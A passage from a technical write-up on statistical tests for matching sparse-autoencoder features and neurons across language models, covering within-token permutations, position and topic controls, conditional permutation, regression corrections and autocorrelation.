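The simplest explanation for such a match is that both features respond to the current token. To test whether the match depends on more than that, the researcher permutes B's rows only among positions that hold the same token, so each "bank" in A's text is paired with some "bank" in B's. As before, the researcher applies the same permutation to all of B's features and reruns the best-match search after each permutation.

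The token is a confounder, like language in the earlier French example, so the remedy is the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that permuting within groups is a valid test of conditional exchangeability, the hypothesis that reordering the rows within each group leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

As with the within-document shuffle, the null is centred on the correlation produced by the group averages. For the two features that fire on unrelated halves of the occurrences of "the", the null has a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so the observed score is typical of the null. If both features fired on the same half, for instance wherever "the" follows a preposition, the score would be 1 and would pass the test easily.

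If both features fire on every "the", each permutation reproduces the observed score of 1, so the p-value is also 1. The token explains the whole match and leaves nothing else to test, so this p-value doesn't mean that the match is false.

### Adding position and topic

Two features may respond to the same occurrences of a token because both respond to position. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance of the activations in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, mainly because of enormous values at the first position. Leaving out that position reduced the share to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7 percent without the first position, so dropping one token is not always enough.

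Their SAEs also show how misleading a match based on position can be. In Llama, 62 SAE features jointly represented the dominant direction and fired almost only at the first position. Just 3 percent of them had a counterpart with a similar direction in an SAE trained from another random seed. But the 62 features would still match well by activations, because they all fire in the same place.

To control for position, the researcher permutes activations only among occurrences of the same token in the same range of positions. The ranges can double in length (1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on), since activations change fastest near the start. A match above this null means that the features tend to activate on the same occurrences of a token, and that neither the token nor its rough position explains the overlap.

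Topic can also produce a match. Two features might both fire on "cell" in biology texts but not in texts about prisons. Their agreement would then go beyond what token identity explains, but perhaps only because each responds to biology. Permuting within the same token, position range and topic tests whether the features still agree among biology texts.

Permuting only among positions with the same current token still leaves simple explanations open, such as the previous word. If almost 70 percent of features reconstruct common pairs of tokens, as Dooms and Wilhelm estimate for one family of SAEs, many matches that go beyond the current token may depend on the last two. The researcher could permute only among positions where the last two tokens are the same, then the last three, and so on. But the text up to a token determines a language model's activation there. If the researcher held all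 of that text fixed, neither feature could vary and no match could pass. No null can therefore remove the influence of the shared text altogether, so the researcher has to decide which shared responses are too simple to count.

### Running out of data

Groups defined by several properties quickly become too small. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so grouping by token, ten position ranges and twenty topics gives about 10 million possible groups, twice the number of tokens in the corpus. A token that is alone in its group cannot move, so it contributes the same amount to every null score.

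Suppose a word occurs 50 times, and two features each fire on the same three occurrences. If the test permutes all 50 occurrences together, the probability that all three coincide is 1 in 19,600. If it permutes only within groups, and the three occurrences fall into separate groups of five, the probability is 1 in 125. If each of the three is alone in its group, the probability is 1, so the test cannot detect a match.

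Chen and colleagues describe a method for groups of only two, which suits this problem. The researcher pairs occurrences of the same token that are similar in position and topic. A pair scores +1 if both features are more active on the same member, −1 if they are more active on different members, and 0 if either feature is equally active on both members. If the features are unrelated apart from the matched properties, +1 and −1 are about equally likely.

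For sparse features, most pairs score 0 because at least one of the features is inactive on both members. If the remaining pairs are independent and all score +1, five pairs give a p-value of 1/32, but a Bonferroni correction for 98,304 features requires 21 pairs.

### Using a model of the confounder

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, by Thomas Berrett and colleagues, avoids hard groups. The test needs an estimate of q(y | z), the probability that B's feature has activation y when the confounder has value z. It then draws permutations with unequal probabilities:

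probability of a permutation π ∝ the product over positions i of q(y(π(i)) | z(i))

For example, suppose B's feature fires on 60 percent of the occurrences of "bank" and 10 percent of the occurrences of "branch", and that it fired once in a sample with one of each. The weight for firing only on "bank" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the weight for firing only on "branch" is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The test therefore places the activation on "bank" 93 percent of the time. Activations can move between words, but each word keeps roughly its usual share of them.

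A model of q helps with rare combinations of token, position and topic because it can draw on similar cases. Estimating q requires only model B, so the researcher can use as much additional text as the budget allows. However, errors in the estimate can raise the false positive rate. The method also needs a separate model for each feature, so it doesn't naturally preserve co-firing in a best-match search.

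A simpler method is regression, in which the researcher predicts each feature's activation from the confounder, subtracts the prediction, and correlates what is left. If the confounder is the token, the prediction is the feature's average activation on that token. Even a token that occurs only once in the test corpus contributes information if the averages come from separate text.

Cui and colleagues applied the same idea to whole layers. For each network, they computed the similarity of every pair of inputs and subtracted the part linearly predictable from the similarity of the raw inputs. The score for the two random image networks fell from 0.99 to 0.43, while the score for the trained and fine-tuned networks fell only from 0.95 to 0.72, so the second pair now scored higher, as expected.

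Cui and colleagues also tested the correction on text, comparing a multilingual language model with versions fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. The models fine-tuned on languages less like English should have changed more. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it, though with only four languages. The correction helped less in deeper layers, where they suspect that the effect of the input can no longer be separated out and subtracted.

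Dooms and Wilhelm add a table to the SAE with one learned vector per token, so its features need not represent the token itself. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5 percent of features responded strongly to any single token presented alone. If features from two such SAEs matched, a shared response to one token, such as "the", would be a less likely explanation.

### Autocorrelation returns

Permuting activations among occurrences of the same token breaks up a feature's firing episodes, just as a token shuffle does, so the null distribution is again too narrow for features that stay active over many tokens.

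Suppose the corpus has 5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and "the" occurs 50 times in every document. A's feature now fires on every "the" in half of the documents, and B's feature on every "the" in an unrelated half. Their correlation is still about 0.49, and permuting among occurrences of "the" still gives a standard deviation of 0.001. But each feature now fires on either all 50 occurrences in a document or none of them, so the true standard deviation is √50, or about 7, times as large. About 41 percent of such unrelated pairs would pass a 5 percent test.

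Features that share a word would also pass a document permutation, so passing both tests separately does not show that a match goes beyond the token.

One fix is to use only one occurrence of the token from each document. If the documents are independent draws, these occurrences are exchangeable and the test is exact. However, the test then uses only 5,000 of the 250,000 occurrences. Different tokens from one document can still belong to the same episode, so the researcher should test each token separately and correct for the number of tests.

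Another repair uses all the text. The researcher subtracts each feature's token averages, multiplies the two remainders at every token, and adds up the products in each document d to get a single number S(d). The test statistic is

T = (sum of S(d)) / √(sum of S(d)²)

If the features are related only through the token, T is approximately standard normal when many documents contribute. Dependence within a document does not invalidate this approximation, because each document counts as one observation. The approximation fails for features that fire in only a few documents.

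Permuting documents after subtracting the averages makes the test too lenient. The remainders are large only where the features sometimes fire, which in the first example is on "the". In the real alignment, every "the" lines up with itself. After a document permutation, only about one in twenty lines up with another "the", so the null distribution is √20 ≈ 4.5 times too narrow.

### Features that survive shuffled words

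Verma and colleagues provide some evidence on how much surface form explains. They selected neurons and SAE features that were active mainly in one language or a few, first on normal sentences and then on the same sentences with the words shuffled. They compared the two selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. For two sets of equal size, 0.7 means that 82 percent of the units in each set are also in the other. The similarity was lower for SAE features in several languages written in Latin letters. Changing the script had a much larger effect. When Verma and colleagues rewrote languages such as Hindi in Latin letters, the similarity to the units selected on the original script was typically below 0.3.

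So most of these units depend much more on the words and how they are written than on word order. Two models could have well-matched units for Thai even if they process Thai grammar in entirely different ways.

The result is limited evidence about token identity. An SAE feature qualified only if it was active in at least 98 percent of the examples and on at least 10 percent of the tokens in some language, which favours broad features that are unlikely to depend on word order. Verma and colleagues also compared each model only with itself. They selected units by firing frequency, so a unit could fire on different tokens after the shuffle and still qualify.

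Shuffling also leaves the other words of the sentence in place, so a unit may respond to them as well as to the current token. Permuting among occurrences of the same token would test whether it does. For example, "important" is spelled the same in English and French, so if two features fire on it only in French text, their match depends on more than the token.

Matched neurons can still affect the model's predictions when surface form explains the match. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons selected under both word orders to zero, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose 2.8-fold on Hindi text and by 12 percent on English. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed it by about 5 percent.

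### Which null tests which claim

Random rotations can test whether single neurons match better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and untrained networks can be used to test whether training produced the match. Gerasimov and colleagues connect the untrained-network control with the finding that SAEs trained on randomly initialized language models can also yield plausible explanations.

| Claim | Null that tests it | What could still explain a match that passes |
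|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Document permutation, or circular shifts of one long text | A shared response to one word or language |
| Beyond language or kind of text | Document permutation within each language and kind of text | A shared response to one word |
| Beyond token identity | Permutation among occurrences of the same token, one per document | Position, topic or the previous word |
| Beyond token, position and topic | The same, within each position range and topic | Nearby words |
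| Specific to single neurons | Random rotation of the neurons in a layer | A shared response to one word |
| Learned in training | The same search between untrained networks | Simple word statistics that both models learned |
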